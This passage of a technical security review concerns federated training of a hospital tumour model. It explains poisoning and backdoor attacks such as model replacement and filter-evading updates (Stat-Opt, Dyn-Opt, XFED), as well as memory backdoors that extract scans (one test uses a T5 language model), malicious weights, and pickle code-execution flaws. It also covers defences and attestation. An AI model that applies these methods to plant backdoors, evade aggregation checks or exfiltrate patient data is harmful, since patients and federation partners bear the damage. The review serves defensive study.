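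A hospital signing the certificate for its own server would not solve the vendor's problem, because the hospital could still open the machine even though the certificate was correct. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers who have physical access to the organisation's own machines. A list of ten approved processors has the same limitation, since a dishonest hospital's processor would be on it. Hospitals that can't use a large cloud could compromise by using a server in a commercial data centre whose operator controls physical access and signs the certificate.

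### Questions for a supplier

The vendor should put the following questions to whoever supplies the protected clients, before any hospital receives the model.

| Question | Worrying answer | Better answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which processors and memory do the clients use? | AMD Milan. An administrator may be able to forge reports without opening the machine, so the hospital needs different hardware. | A newer processor with DDR5. The interposer attack still works but requires opening the machine. |
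| Does your threat model include someone who can open the machine? | No. The vendor should assume that a determined hospital can copy the model. | Yes. The vendor should ask what stops that person, such as a locked cage to which the hospital has no key, and who has tested it. |
| What proves where a machine is? | Nothing, or a certificate from the hospital. The hospital may still have physical access. | A certificate from a cloud or data-centre company. The vendor has to trust that company's staff instead of the hospital's. |
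| Which processors may join? | Any genuine one. Someone could impersonate a protected client with a key from an unrelated server. | Only the ten registered ones. This keeps outsiders away but does not stop a dishonest hospital. |
| How do you check that the GPU belongs to the same machine? | We check the two separately. A hospital could borrow another computer's GPU report. | The processor's report covers the link. This helps as long as nobody can forge that report. |
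| How quickly can you exclude a machine whose key has leaked? | When the manufacturer revokes the key. The attacker may stay for many rounds. | Before the next round, through our own list. The attacker keeps every model copied so far. |
| Have you tested the training software for leaks through repeated ciphertexts and memory access patterns? | No. On servers that let the host read ciphertext, an administrator might rebuild a similar model. | Yes. The vendor should ask for results on a model of similar size, and for the loss of accuracy if the defence adds noise. |

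## Estimating the damage from altered training on a client

An administrator who defeats a TEE, or whose machine never had one, can alter the training as well as copy the model. The damage depends on how much of the training they control, how much weight the server gives their hospital's update, and whether they want the model to fail everywhere or only on certain scans.

### From false data to invented updates

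Feeding false data to unaltered code requires the least power of the attacker's options. In *label flipping*, for example, the attacker replaces correct answers with wrong ones. A hospital's data team could delete the tumour outlines from some of its scans. The unaltered code limits what this can achieve. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the limit with a function that returns the larger of two numbers. Its gradient with respect to either number is always 0 or 1, so no false data can produce a gradient of 50. An attacker who writes the update directly can send 50 or any other value.

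More false data can partly make up for this. When Shejwalkar and colleagues trained on more mislabelled handwriting, the updates became larger and reduced the model's accuracy on good data further. Federated averaging can strengthen the effect because it weights clients by their number of examples. If ten hospitals have 1,000 scans each and one of them adds 8,000 false scans, it holds 9,000 of the 18,000 scans and its update gets half the weight in the average. Capping the number of scans counted per hospital would prevent this.

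Skipping training steps requires some control over the program or its settings. Suppose one of ten hospitals wants the finished model without doing its share of the training, and returns an update of zero. The average update is then nine-tenths of what the other nine would have produced alone. Training slows a little, and the model learns nothing from that hospital's patients. Making one pass over the data instead of five would do less harm.

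Changing the code lets the attacker train towards a different goal. The simplest change reverses a sign, so that each step increases the model's error instead of reducing it. Shejwalkar and colleagues use this method and then rescale the result to the average size of an honest update. Another change adds a penalty for looking unusual. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a benchmark of 15 attacks and 17 defences, give the formula as

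$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{unusual}}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$ is the error on the attacker's chosen training data and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{unusual}}$ measures how far the result is from what the server would expect. A smaller $\alpha$ makes the attack harder to notice but also weaker.

An attacker who can write the update directly doesn't need to train at all. They could send random numbers, or reverse the honest update and enlarge it. Suppose all ten hospitals would have sent the same update $\Delta$, but one sends $-c\,\Delta$ instead. The average becomes

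$$\frac{9\Delta - c\,\Delta}{10} = \frac{9-c}{10}\,\Delta$$

With $c = 1$, training continues at 80% of its normal speed. With $c = 9$, the model stops improving, and with any larger value it gets worse each round. If two hospitals do this together, the model stops improving at $c = 4$.

### General damage and backdoors

An attacker can use any of these methods for an untargeted attack, and most of them to plant a backdoor. A backdoor in the tumour model might make it report a scan as healthy whenever a small mark appears in the corner.

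Shejwalkar and colleagues distinguish backdoors triggered by something artificial, such as this mark, from those triggered by a property the input already has. In a hospital, someone has to add the mark to a patient's scan when the model is in use, so only people who can edit scans can exploit the backdoor. If the trigger is instead the typical image quality of one make of scanner, the model will fail on those scans without any further action by the attacker.

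*Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025), a review of 50 papers on defences, calls backdoors much weaker than untargeted attacks because backdoors affect only some inputs. This ranking is reasonable for a keyboard that suggests words, but less convincing for a medical model, where missed tumours in a small group of patients could do more harm than a general failure that the vendor notices before release.

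### Replacing the model in one round

Bagdasaryan and colleagues showed in *How to Backdoor Federated Learning* (2020) that a single client can overwrite the global model with one of its own. The method, called *model replacement*, follows from the averaging formula. With $K$ equal clients, the new global model is

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Delta_k$$

Suppose client 1 has trained a model $x$ with a backdoor and wants $w_{t+1}$ to equal $x$. Solving for its update gives

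$$\Delta_1 = K\,(x - w_t) - \sum_{k=2}^{K}\Delta_k$$

The client doesn't know the other updates in advance. Late in training, however, honest updates are usually small and partly cancel out, so the client can ignore them and send

$$\Delta_1 \approx K\,(x - w_t)$$

The attacker therefore has to multiply the difference between its own model and the global model by the number of clients, $K$. If the clients have unequal amounts of data, the factor is $n/n_1$, the total number of examples divided by the attacker's own. If the server multiplies the average by a learning rate $\eta$, the factor for clients with equal amounts of data is $K/\eta$. According to Zhang and colleagues, an attacker who doesn't know these values can estimate the factor by experiment.

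For ten equal hospitals, the factor is 10. Take one weight that currently stands at 0.50 and that the attacker wants to change to 0.20. The other nine hospitals each want to raise it by 0.01. The attacker sends $10 \times (-0.30) = -3.0$, and the server computes

$$0.50 + \frac{-3.0 + 9 \times 0.01}{10} = 0.209$$

The attacker misses the target by less than 0.01. Without the scaling, the weight would have reached only 0.479. The same calculation applies to each of the 100 million weights, so one hospital can replace the whole model in one round. Two colluding hospitals would each need to scale by a factor of only 5. One phone among the 6,500 in a round of Google's keyboard training would need to scale by a factor of 6,500.

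Honest clients may gradually erase the backdoor in later rounds. An attack called Neurotoxin makes the backdoor last longer by changing only weights that honest training rarely changes. Limiting the size of updates makes model replacement much harder, so later attacks keep their updates within the range of honest ones.

### Attacks that pass a filter

Honest updates differ from one another, so a server that filters out unusual ones has to allow some variation. An attacker can therefore send the most harmful update that the filter will still accept.

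The attacker first estimates the average honest update, $\bar{\Delta}$. They can train honestly on the data of the clients they control, or use the other hospitals' average from the previous round, which any hospital can calculate under plain averaging. *Stat-Opt*, an attack from 2020, then sends

$$\Delta' = -\gamma\,\mathrm{sign}(\bar{\Delta})$$

The attacker changes every weight by the same amount, $\gamma$, in the opposite direction to honest training. If the average honest update for three weights is 0.020, −0.010 and 0.005, the attacker sends $-\gamma$, $+\gamma$ and $-\gamma$. They test different values of $\gamma$ on a copy of the server's rule until the rule accepts the update.

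*Dyn-Opt*, from 2021, starts from the honest average and moves away from it:

$$\Delta' = \bar{\Delta} + \gamma\,\omega$$

The direction $\omega$ depends on the data, and the attacker looks for the largest $\gamma$ that passes the filter. One possible direction is the exact opposite of the honest average, $\omega = -\bar{\Delta}/\lVert\bar{\Delta}\rVert$, where $\lVert\bar{\Delta}\rVert$ is the length of the average update. The formula then becomes

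$$\Delta' = \left(1 - \frac{\gamma}{\lVert\bar{\Delta}\rVert}\right)\bar{\Delta}$$

A small $\gamma$ only shrinks the update, which slows training slightly. Once $\gamma$ exceeds the length of the average, the update points backwards. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider Dyn-Opt much stronger than Stat-Opt because it adapts the direction to the data and uses the largest possible $\gamma$.

An attacker who doesn't know the server's rule can use a variant called Min-Max. The attacker chooses the largest $\gamma$ that keeps the false update no further from any honest update than the two most different honest updates are from each other. When clients have uneven data, the honest updates are further apart, so the attacker can use a larger $\gamma$. In tests by Zhang and colleagues on handwritten digits, Min-Max reduced average accuracy from 98.5% to 91.4% when all clients had similar data, but from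 91.4% to 35.2% when they had different mixes of digits. Hospitals with different patients and scanners are closer to the second case.

These attacks usually assume that the attacker can see several clients' updates. Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026), in *XFED*, remove that assumption. Each compromised client works alone and sees only its own data and the global models it has received. It computes an honest update $\Delta_1$ and then pushes it backwards:

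$$\Delta' = \Delta_1 - \mu\,\frac{\Delta_1}{\lVert\Delta_1\rVert}, \qquad \mu = \lVert \mathrm{med} + \lambda\,\mathrm{mad}\rVert$$

To choose $\mu$, the client looks at how much each weight of the global model changed in past rounds, since the size of these changes should show roughly how much variation the server accepts. For each weight, $\mathrm{med}$ is the median change and $\mathrm{mad}$ is the typical distance from that median. The setting $\lambda$, which was 4 in the main tests, controls how aggressive the attack is.

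### How much accuracy the attacks cost

Zhang and colleagues tested attacks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, small colour photographs in ten classes. The table averages results over many ways of combining updates, with both similar and uneven data across clients. "Success" is how often the model gives the attacker's chosen answer on targeted inputs.

| Attack | MNIST accuracy | MNIST success | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 success |
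|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.1% | – | 71.2% | – |
| Random update | 66.5% | – | 50.3% | – |
| Reversed update | 57.9% | – | 54.2% | – |
| Stat-Opt | 60.9% | – | 50.5% | – |
| Min-Max | 60.3% | – | 65.7% | – |
| Copy of another client's honest update | 93.7% | – | 65.5% | – |
| Flipped labels | 91.5% | 26.6% | 70.1% | 9.1% |
| Backdoor through false data only | 94.2% | 73.3% | 69.7% | 74.2% |
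| Backdoor with model replacement | 69.9% | 58.4% | 63.4% | 57.3% |

The backdoor that used only false data is the most worrying result for a vendor that relies on TEEs. It lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points and worked almost three-quarters of the time, although the attacker did not alter the code or the update. Adding model replacement made the backdoor less successful on average and easier to notice. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the simpler attack did better because it has fewer settings to tune for each dataset.

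Direct control of the update made a much bigger difference for untargeted attacks. Flipped labels lowered accuracy by only one to four points, compared with 17 to 37 for reversed updates. Random and reversed updates did about as much damage as Stat-Opt on average, but the averages partly obscure the effect of defences. Many defences can remove crude updates, while Stat-Opt is designed to get past them. With plain averaging, attacks on the updates reduced accuracy to an average of 62.4% on MNIST and 57.2% on CIFAR-10.

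In the tests of XFED, 20% of the clients were malicious. The next table covers three datasets: MNIST with 100 clients, CIFAR-10 with 50, and customer purchase records with 10,000. Of the rules in the table, the median takes the middle value for each weight, the trimmed mean drops the most extreme values before averaging the rest, and Multi-Krum averages the updates that lie closest together.

| Rule for combining updates | MNIST, without and with attack | CIFAR-10, without and with attack | Purchases, without and with attack |
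|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 95.0% → 13.6% | 86.5% → 10.0% | 75.1% → 4.4% |
| Median | 94.6% → 82.4% | 82.4% → 56.3% | 72.4% → 27.7% |
| Trimmed mean | 94.7% → 79.5% | 80.4% → 29.2% | 74.0% → 13.1% |
| Multi-Krum | 94.6% → 82.1% | 81.6% → 59.6% | 74.8% → 34.6% |

With plain averaging, the CIFAR-10 model did no better than random guessing among ten classes. On MNIST, five defences more elaborate than averaging failed even when only 5% of the clients were malicious.

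The MNIST results are a poor guide to the tumour model. Khan and colleagues regard MNIST as unusually resistant to poisoning, and found that about 30% of the defence papers they reviewed tested only on it. The benchmark's results with uneven data show that MNIST models can still fail badly, but CIFAR-10 is a more useful comparison. Classifying images from either dataset is very different from outlining tumours on large scans, so a vendor should run these attacks on its own model before estimating the loss.

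### Who could control a fifth of the clients

Many studies assume that 20% of clients are malicious. In the ten-hospital example, that is two hospitals, which the safer threat model already allows for. In a federation of phones, an attacker would need far more effort to control the same share.

Shejwalkar and colleagues, who include Google researchers, argue that such shares are unrealistic in cross-device systems. They propose upper limits of about 0.1% of clients for data poisoning and 0.01% for false updates, which are harder because the attacker has to break into the device. Google's keyboard app had about a billion installations, so an attacker would need 250 million phones to control 25% of the clients. The attacker would have to buy phones at about $25 each, rent a network of infected ones or take over a popular app, then avoid detection and keep the malicious code compatible with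 an app that changes often. Someone with that much control could make money more directly by stealing passwords or committing bank fraud.

| | Ten hospitals | 35.5 million phones | One billion phones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clients needed for a tenth of the average | 1 | about 3.6 million | 100 million |
| Cost of buying them at $25 each | – | about $89 million | $2.5 billion |
| Clients at the 0.01% limit | none | 3,550 | 100,000 |

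The middle column uses the number of phones available for Google's Japanese keyboard model. Its calculation assumes that every phone has the same amount of data and the same chance of being selected.

Mouri and colleagues reply that malware could infect many phones and then work independently on each, without a central server that investigators could find. Attackers would then not have to coordinate the phones, but infecting them would still be difficult. By their figures, 20% of a federation with a million clients is 200,000 devices.

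Shejwalkar and colleagues also tested attacks at the shares of compromised clients they consider realistic. With plain averaging, false data on 0.1% of clients reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 86.6% to 85.1%, and false updates from 0.01% of clients reduced it to 82.9%. On purchase records, false data reduced accuracy from 85.4% to 85.3%, and false updates reduced it to 76.4%. They conclude that even plain averaging is highly robust in practice, but a loss of nine percentage points would be serious for many products. With simple defences, the losses were 1% or less.

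There are two reasons to be cautious about the result for plain averaging. First, it is the best accuracy the model reached in any round, whereas Mouri and colleagues average the accuracy over the last tenth of the rounds. The best round is a fair measure only if the server can recognise it and keep that version of the model. Second, the simulated server selected only 25 to 50 clients per round. If 0.01% of clients are malicious, about one in 200 rounds of 50 clients would include a malicious one, compared with nearly half of rounds of 6,500 phones. A single malicious client is enough to overwrite the model if nothing limits its update.

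Shejwalkar and colleagues consider false updates impractical in federations of organisations such as hospitals and banks, because these organisations have contracts and professionally maintained software, and an attacker would have to break in and stay undetected for a long time. They also found that untargeted data poisoning had no effect in such federations, but they mainly considered individual patients or customers whose false records end up in an organisation's data. A hospital's own data team could mislabel far more records, and the hospital's administrator would not need to break in.

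### Clients that damage the shared model for their own benefit

A hospital that competes with the others might want to spoil the shared model while keeping a good one for itself. *FedThief* (Zhang and Ye, 2025) describes a way to do this. Each malicious client uses three models. The first follows the global model and produces the false updates. The second is a private model that the client trains honestly, sharing the gradients with the other attackers. The third shows how the false updates affect the result. The client uses some of its own data to learn how much weight to give each model's predictions, then uses the weighted combination to improve its private model.

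Zhang and Ye tested this with 50 clients that held similar data. The table gives the results on CIFAR-10 with plain averaging. The "Little Is Enough" attack adds small changes within the normal variation of updates, and Min-Sum is closely related to Min-Max.

| Attack | Malicious clients | Shared model without attack | Shared model under attack | Attackers' combined model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little Is Enough | 20% | 61.3% | 50.8% | 53.1% |
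| Little Is Enough | 40% | 61.3% | 41.4% | 52.2% |
| Min-Sum | 20% | 61.3% | 54.9% | 57.6% |
| Min-Sum | 40% | 61.3% | 38.8% | 56.0% |

In every row, the attackers' model was less accurate than the shared model would have been without the attack. A hospital that only wants the best model would therefore do better to train honestly and copy the shared model. FedThief makes sense only for a client that gains from having a better model than its competitors. The attackers' advantage was small when 20% of clients were malicious, and on MNIST it sometimes disappeared. A single dishonest hospital would also have no other attackers to share gradients with.

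Alipour and Amiri (2025), in *Power to the Clients*, study a client that tries to erase everyone else's contribution. This "dictator" keeps a private model, $v_t$, that it trains only on its own data. In each round, it sends an update that moves the global model to where the private model would be next. Their server adds the updates instead of averaging them. For ten equal hospitals under federated averaging, the equivalent update is

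$$\Delta_1 = 10\,(v_{t+1} - w_t)$$

This is model replacement repeated in every round, with the private model as the target. The other hospitals influence the global model for one round before the dictator removes their contribution, so only the updates from the last round remain.

In the experiments, five clients each held two of the ten classes. When the first client became a dictator on MNIST, the model's accuracy on that client's digits rose from 96.2% to 99.6%, and its accuracy on all the other digits fell to zero. It fell that far partly because the data was divided so sharply, since a model trained only on the digits 0 and 1 never learns to recognize a 7. Different hospitals have many similar cases, so the other nine hospitals would probably get a model about as good as one hospital could train alone. They would still have wasted their work, and the model could be unsafe for patients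 unlike those at the dictator's hospital.

Several dictators can cooperate, but if every client tries to become one independently, the updates overcorrect and the model gets steadily worse.

### What the server can observe

The table assumes that the server sees each hospital's update and regularly tests the global model on scans of its own.

| Attack | Hospital's update | Global model |
|---|---|---|
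| Mislabelled scans | may resemble an update from a hospital with unusual patients | little change, unless the hospital adds many false scans |
| Backdoor through false data | often close to an honest update | normal accuracy on scans without the trigger |
| Skipped steps | smaller than usual, or exactly zero | slightly slower improvement |
| Random or reversed update | unlike the others, and often very large | slower improvement or a clear fall in accuracy |
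| Model replacement | about ten times the difference between the attacker's model and the global model | a sudden change in one round, possibly with normal accuracy |
| Stat-Opt | a normal distance from the others, but every weight changes by the same amount | a gradual loss |
| Dyn-Opt or XFED | a normal distance from the others, but pointing partly or fully backwards | a gradual loss |
| FedThief | the same as the attack it uses, with no trace of the private model | a loss that the attackers partly avoid |
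| Dictator | very large, and opposed to what the others sent one round earlier | good results for one hospital's patients and worse results for others |

Secure aggregation hides the middle column, so the server would have to rely on its tests of the global model. Those tests may not reveal a gradual loss of accuracy, because nobody knows how accurate the model should have been. Shejwalkar and colleagues give the example of a model that could have reached 85% accuracy but reaches only 78–82% under attack. The vendor might assume that 80% is the best it can get from ten hospitals' data and never look for an attacker.

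## Inspecting code and weights that the server sends

A hospital in a federation runs a program and loads weights that someone else has supplied. In the ten-hospital example, the vendor, an intruder on the vendor's server, or the supplier of a software library could misuse either one to extract patients' scans. Neither encrypted connections nor a TEE would prevent this, because the harmful instructions would be in the program or weights that the hospital had agreed to use.

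### Training code that memorises scans

Luzon, Amit and colleagues (2024), in *Memory Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks*, describe altered training code that secretly gives a model a second task. The model learns its normal job, but it also learns to reproduce particular training examples when it receives matching patterns. For a model that processes images, the attack has four steps:

1. The altered code selects training images and numbers them.
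2. It turns each number into a pattern, such as an image with small squares in certain positions.
3. It trains the model on its normal task and, at the same time, to answer each pattern with the matching image.
4. After training, the attacker sends the finished model the patterns for 1, 2, 3 and so on, and collects the images.

Anyone who knows the numbering rule can recreate the patterns, so the attacker doesn't have to take a list of them out of the hospital. Numbers that the code never used produce only noise, so the attacker can tell real images from invented ones.

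In the code, the change can be as small as one extra term in the loss, the quantity that training reduces:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_i d\big(f(t_i),\, s_i\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$ is the model's error on its normal task, $t_i$ is the pattern for image $s_i$, and $f(t_i)$ is the model's output for that pattern. $d$ measures how far $f(t_i)$ is from $s_i$, and $\lambda$ sets the importance of the hidden task. Luzon and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 100.

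A classifier's output is too small to contain an image. A classifier with 100 classes outputs only 100 numbers, so the attack retrieves one 10 by 10 pixel patch at a time and needs 27 queries for a small colour photograph. A model that outlines tumours returns a value for every pixel and can therefore return a whole image.

| Model and training data | Examples memorised | Normal performance, without and with the attack |
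|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, small photographs in 100 classes | 200 | 65.2% → 63.3% |
| Vision transformer, the same photographs | 5,000 | 71.4% → 62.2% |
| Vision transformer, faces of 400 people | 5,000 | 70% → about 61% |
| Vision transformer that outlines regions in brain scans | all 3,000 | 0.88 → about 0.84 (overlap with the correct outline) |
| T5 language model, programming tasks | 10,000 | 31% → 28% |

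On a scale where 1 means identical, the 5,000 photographs recovered from the vision transformer scored 0.92 and the 200 from VGG-16 scored 0.72. The language model reproduced working equivalents of 96% of the programs, but only 27% of 5,000 general instructions almost exactly.

The brain-scan model is the most relevant to the hospitals. Its whole dataset could be recovered from it, with only a small loss of accuracy in the model. It had 21.7 million weights. The hospitals' model has almost five times as many, but each of their scans contains about five times as many pixel values. By simple proportion, the hospitals' model could memorise roughly 2,600 scans. That estimate is probably too high, because capacity grew more slowly than model size in the tests.

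Luzon and colleagues trained each model in one place. In a federation, averaging might blur what each hospital's copy had memorised, but a server that receives each update separately could add it to the global model and query that hospital's own version. It would be easier for a dishonest server operator to alter the code so that it copies pixels straight into the update, then leave that update out of the average. An update of 100 million numbers has room for about 380 uncompressed scans. The memory backdoor is more useful to someone who has tampered with a library and can query the finished model but never sees the updates.

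The vendor could defend its online service against that person. Luzon and colleagues detected their patterns almost perfectly by measuring entropy, roughly how disordered an image's values are. A less visible version hides the number in the top row of an ordinary image. It escapes this test, but a similar test on the model's outputs catches it. This version also failed completely on the brain-scan model. Luzon and colleagues expect later attacks to use patterns that are harder to detect. The service's operator has to run these tests, so they don't protect the hospitals from the vendor itself.

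### Weights that make updates reveal scans

The server can also extract scans without changing the code, by sending weights that make a hospital's honest update reveal more than usual. The simplest case uses a fully connected layer, in which each unit multiplies every input by a weight, adds the results and then adds a constant called a bias. For a single scan, the gradients are

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial W_{ji}} = \delta_j\, x_i, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial b_j} = \delta_j$$

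where $x_i$ is the value of pixel $i$, $W_{ji}$ is the weight between that pixel and unit $j$, $b_j$ is the unit's bias, and $\delta_j$ shows how strongly the error $\ell$ depends on the unit's result. Dividing the first gradient by the second gives the pixel. If the gradient of the bias is 0.5 and the gradients of two weights are 0.1 and 0.4, the pixels are 0.2 and 0.8.

Normally a batch contains many scans and their gradients blend together. A malicious server therefore chooses weights that make a unit respond to only one scan in the batch. In an attack called feature fishing, the server picks a property such as brightness and a range of values that each scan has a one in $M$ chance of falling into. In a batch of $M$ scans, the probability that exactly one falls into the range is

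$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{M}\right)^{M-1}$$

This is 38% for a batch of 16 and never falls below about 37%, however large the batch.

*Hear No Evil* (Wang and Li, 2025) reviews the published attacks of this kind and concludes that none is both effective and hard to detect in realistic conditions. Some attacks insert a fully connected layer at the start of the model, but standard software rejects or ignores weights for a layer that the client's own code doesn't define. Others set the early layers to pass the image through unchanged, which leaves obvious patterns in the weights.

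An attack called SEER is much harder to spot because the server produces the weights by ordinary training, together with a secret decoder. It can pick out one image, such as the darkest, from a batch of 512 more than 90% of the time. However, it relies on batch normalisation layers, which rescale each image's values using the average of the whole batch. Many newer models instead use layers that treat each image separately. SEER also works best when the client takes a single training step. A hospital that makes five passes over 1,000 scans in batches of 16 takes just over 300 steps, which should overwrite most of the server's preparation.

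For clients that want more assurance, Wang and Li propose a short warm-up before each round. The client takes five training steps on 128 random examples and records the mean, spread and largest value of the weights in the layers that attackers usually target. For batch normalisation, it records the layer's outputs instead. It then calculates how far each new value $x$ is from the earlier ones:

$$Z = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma}$$

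where $\mu$ is their mean and $\sigma$ their standard deviation. If any $Z$ exceeds a threshold, the client skips the round. The test took less than a second on a fast consumer GPU. Scores for an honest image model stayed below 4,000, while feature fishing produced one of almost 100 billion. An older test, which looks for a single example that dominates the gradient, caught feature fishing but missed an attack that extracts many examples at once.

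A threshold could easily fit between 4,000 and 100 billion, but a subtler attack might fall inside the honest range. *MAUI* (2025) describes an attack whose weights have to pass anomaly detection. It targets federations in which clients take an existing model and train only its final layer, and it tries to reconstruct their data from that layer's gradients alone. Wang and Li's reassurance therefore applies best to federations that train the whole model for many steps per round, as the ten hospitals do.

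### Files and messages that run code

A received file can also attack the hospital's computer directly. Loading a file in *pickle*, Python's usual format, runs any code hidden in it, so a malicious file could start a program that reads the scans. *A Study on the Security Risks of Model Sharing in Federated Learning* (Di Gennaro, Zanero and Carminati, 2026) found that older model formats without built-in protection are still widely used.

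The problem has recurred in FLARE. OSV's *CVE-2022-34668* (2022) describes a pickle flaw in early versions of the framework, and the 2026 flaw was in the replacement NVIDIA wrote. In the official CVE record, NVIDIA rated the newer flaw 8.8 out of 10 and noted that an attacker needs only basic access to exploit it. MITRE's *CVE-2026-24178* covers a separate flaw that lets someone without an account bypass the access controls of FLARE's web dashboard. Vulners' *Security Bulletin* (2026), a summary of NVIDIA's April announcement, lists the same corrected version for both 2026 flaws.

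Another framework, FedML, has a simpler weakness. Ana10gy (2026) reports in *FedML-AI FedML &lt;= 0.8.9 Remote Code Execution* that it accepts network messages without a login and passes them directly to pickle. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-5536* (2026) adds that FedML's developers did not respond to the report. A third framework, vantage6, used pickle by default until version 4.0.0, according to NVD's *CVE-2023-23930*.

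Storing a model as plain text or numbers is safer, but the program that loads it can still have flaws. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) reports six such flaws in Keras, a popular machine-learning library, and Skops, a tool for sharing models. Keras stores a model's architecture as text and has a "safe mode" for loading it. Even in safe mode, the text could name a Python function that starts other programs, and Keras would run it as if it were a layer. After the developers restricted which functions a file could name, the researchers used one of the permitted functions to switch safe mode off. With older files, Keras ignored the safe mode setting without a warning. Google's security team told the researchers not to rely on safe mode as a security boundary.

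| Software | Affected versions | Corrected version | How the attack arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLARE, message decoder | before 2.7.2 | 2.7.2 | a message from someone with basic access |
| FLARE, dashboard | before 2.7.2 | 2.7.2 | a request from anyone who can reach the dashboard |
| FedML | up to 0.8.9 | none listed | a message from anyone who can reach the machine |
| Keras, current file format | before 3.9 for the first flaw | 3.9, which the researchers then bypassed | a model file |
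| Keras, older file format | before 3.11.3 | 3.11.3 | a model file |
| Skops | before 0.12.0 for two flaws, before 0.13.0 for a third | 0.13.0 | a model file |

### Checks before and during training

The hospitals should agree on the plan and the code before training starts. OpenFL already works this way. Its plan is a text file that specifies the number of rounds, the batch size, the clients' tasks and the rule for combining their updates. The server asks clients to carry out tasks from this plan. Reina and colleagues contrast this approach with an earlier design that delivers the plan at run time. Fixing the plan also stops a malicious server from reducing local training to a single step, which would make attacks through weights easier. If a framework sends code during training, each hospital should be able to hold back a new version until someone has reviewed it. An agreed plan doesn't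 cover the weights, which change every round.

Reviewers should then trace every term in the loss to the model's stated task, and every input to a real scan. Luzon and colleagues' image attack would add an extra loss term, inputs that the code generates itself, and twice as many images per step as the plan specifies. The program should return only the update and a few agreed measurements, because an extra "measurement" could contain a scan. Running the code on invented scans can reveal unexpected files or network connections, but malicious code could behave normally during a short trial and start memorising later. Code review would also miss a memory backdoor planted through false training data.

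A clean training program can still call a loss function from a library that someone has altered. The project should therefore pin its software by recording the exact version and cryptographic fingerprint of every library and installing nothing else. Pinning doesn't catch malicious code already in the recorded version or prove that every site ran that version. Pinning can also delay repairs. A federation that had pinned FLARE 2.7.1 would have kept the flaws that NVIDIA announced in April 2026, so the plan should name someone who can approve an urgent update.

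Hospitals that already have the architecture code need only numbers from the server, and they can refuse any file format that could contain instructions. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) describes Safetensors as a simple format that prevents code execution entirely, though it recommends no single format for every purpose. PyTorch's `weights_only` setting limits what a pickle file can load, but the study found few developers use it, because of compatibility concerns. Digregorio and colleagues point out that files containing only weights shift the risk to the architecture code, so the hospitals still have to review that code. Scanning files for malicious content is a weak substitute. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-71350* (2026) lists a type of malicious pickle file that the scanner picklescan missed before version 0.0.28, and Digregorio and colleagues'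 attacks got past the scanners on Hugging Face, a large website for sharing models.

In every round, the client should compare the names and sizes of the incoming layers with the agreed architecture and then run the warm-up test. The hospitals should set the test's threshold from honest training runs of their own model, since normal scores may differ from those in Wang and Li's experiments. The test checks for weights that extract data, so it could miss weights that contain an ordinary backdoor. If a confidential virtual machine hides the weights to keep the model secret, a hospital can't test them itself, so the test has to run inside the machine as part of the code that the hospitals reviewed.

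## Verifying which code ran

The ten hospitals can agree on the training code, but each relies on the other nine and the server to run it. Remote attestation is the usual way to check that they do. An ordinary attestation report describes a program only as it starts, and training may continue for weeks, so researchers have looked for evidence that covers the training itself.

### What a start-up report leaves open

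In *SecFL*, Quoc and Fetzer (2021) built a version of OpenFL that relies mainly on start-up attestation. A program called the policy manager checks the TEEs of the server and every client, and releases the keys that decrypt the training code only after a successful check. Quoc and Fetzer conclude that attestation can detect all malicious clients.

That conclusion goes too far. A genuine start-up report establishes that a real TEE loaded a particular program. Suppose the hospitals have agreed that each site will remove damaged scans, train on the rest, add random noise to the update to protect patients, and then return it. With a valid start-up report, a hospital could still depart from this plan in round 40:

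- **Later behaviour.** Someone could exploit a flaw in the running program, or change a setting that it reads from outside the TEE, so that it makes one pass over the scans instead of five.
- **Data.** The report usually contains no *hash* (a short fingerprint of a file's contents) of the scans, because they may not be available when the TEE starts. The hospital could swap them between rounds. SecFL narrows this gap by checking which files the program may read.
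- **Skipped steps.** If cleaning, training and adding noise are separate programs, the hospital could pass the scans straight to the training program. All three programs would still have valid reports.

An auditor who has only start-up reports would have to repeat the whole training to check the final model. Even repeating it correctly may give slightly different weights, because processors round numbers differently.

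### A signed record for every step

Guo, Paverd and colleagues (2024), in *VerifiableFL*, the 2026 version of their ExclaveFL paper, replace the single report with a record for every step. Each step runs in an *exclave*, a hardware environment that stops the machine's operator from changing the program or its data but does not hide them. When the step finishes, a separate security processor signs a record. In simplified form, the record is

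$$r = \mathrm{Sign}\big(H(\text{code}),\; H(\text{inputs}),\; H(\text{outputs})\big)$$

where $H$ turns a file into a hash. Changing a single weight or pixel gives a different hash, so the record ties one output to the exact code and inputs that produced it.

In a typical round, each client runs a training step and a noise step. The server averages the updates in one step and turns the average into the new global model in another. Ten hospitals would produce 22 records per round. The software that moves files between the steps can stay outside the exclaves, because any change it made to a file would alter the file's hash.

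Each hospital stores its scans on a disk with a tree of hashes. Every block of data has a hash, groups of these hashes have their own hashes, and a single hash sits at the top. The exclave checks each block against the tree when reading it, and the top hash goes into the training record. A random value mixed into this hash makes it harder to guess which data it represents.

The auditor first checks the signatures against the chip maker's certificates. Software then links two records whenever an output of one has the same hash as an input of the other. The links form a graph that runs from the final model back to the hospitals' data, and the auditor compares this graph with the one the agreed plan should produce.

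| Deviation | What the auditor finds |
|---|---|
| Altered training code | a code hash that is not on the agreed list |
| Update changed on its way to the server | an input at the server that matches no recorded output |
| Noise step skipped | a direct link from training to averaging |
| Hospital left out of the average | a missing link to the averaging step |
| Scans swapped between rounds | a new top hash for the same hospital |
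| Cleaning step skipped | a training input that no cleaning step produced |

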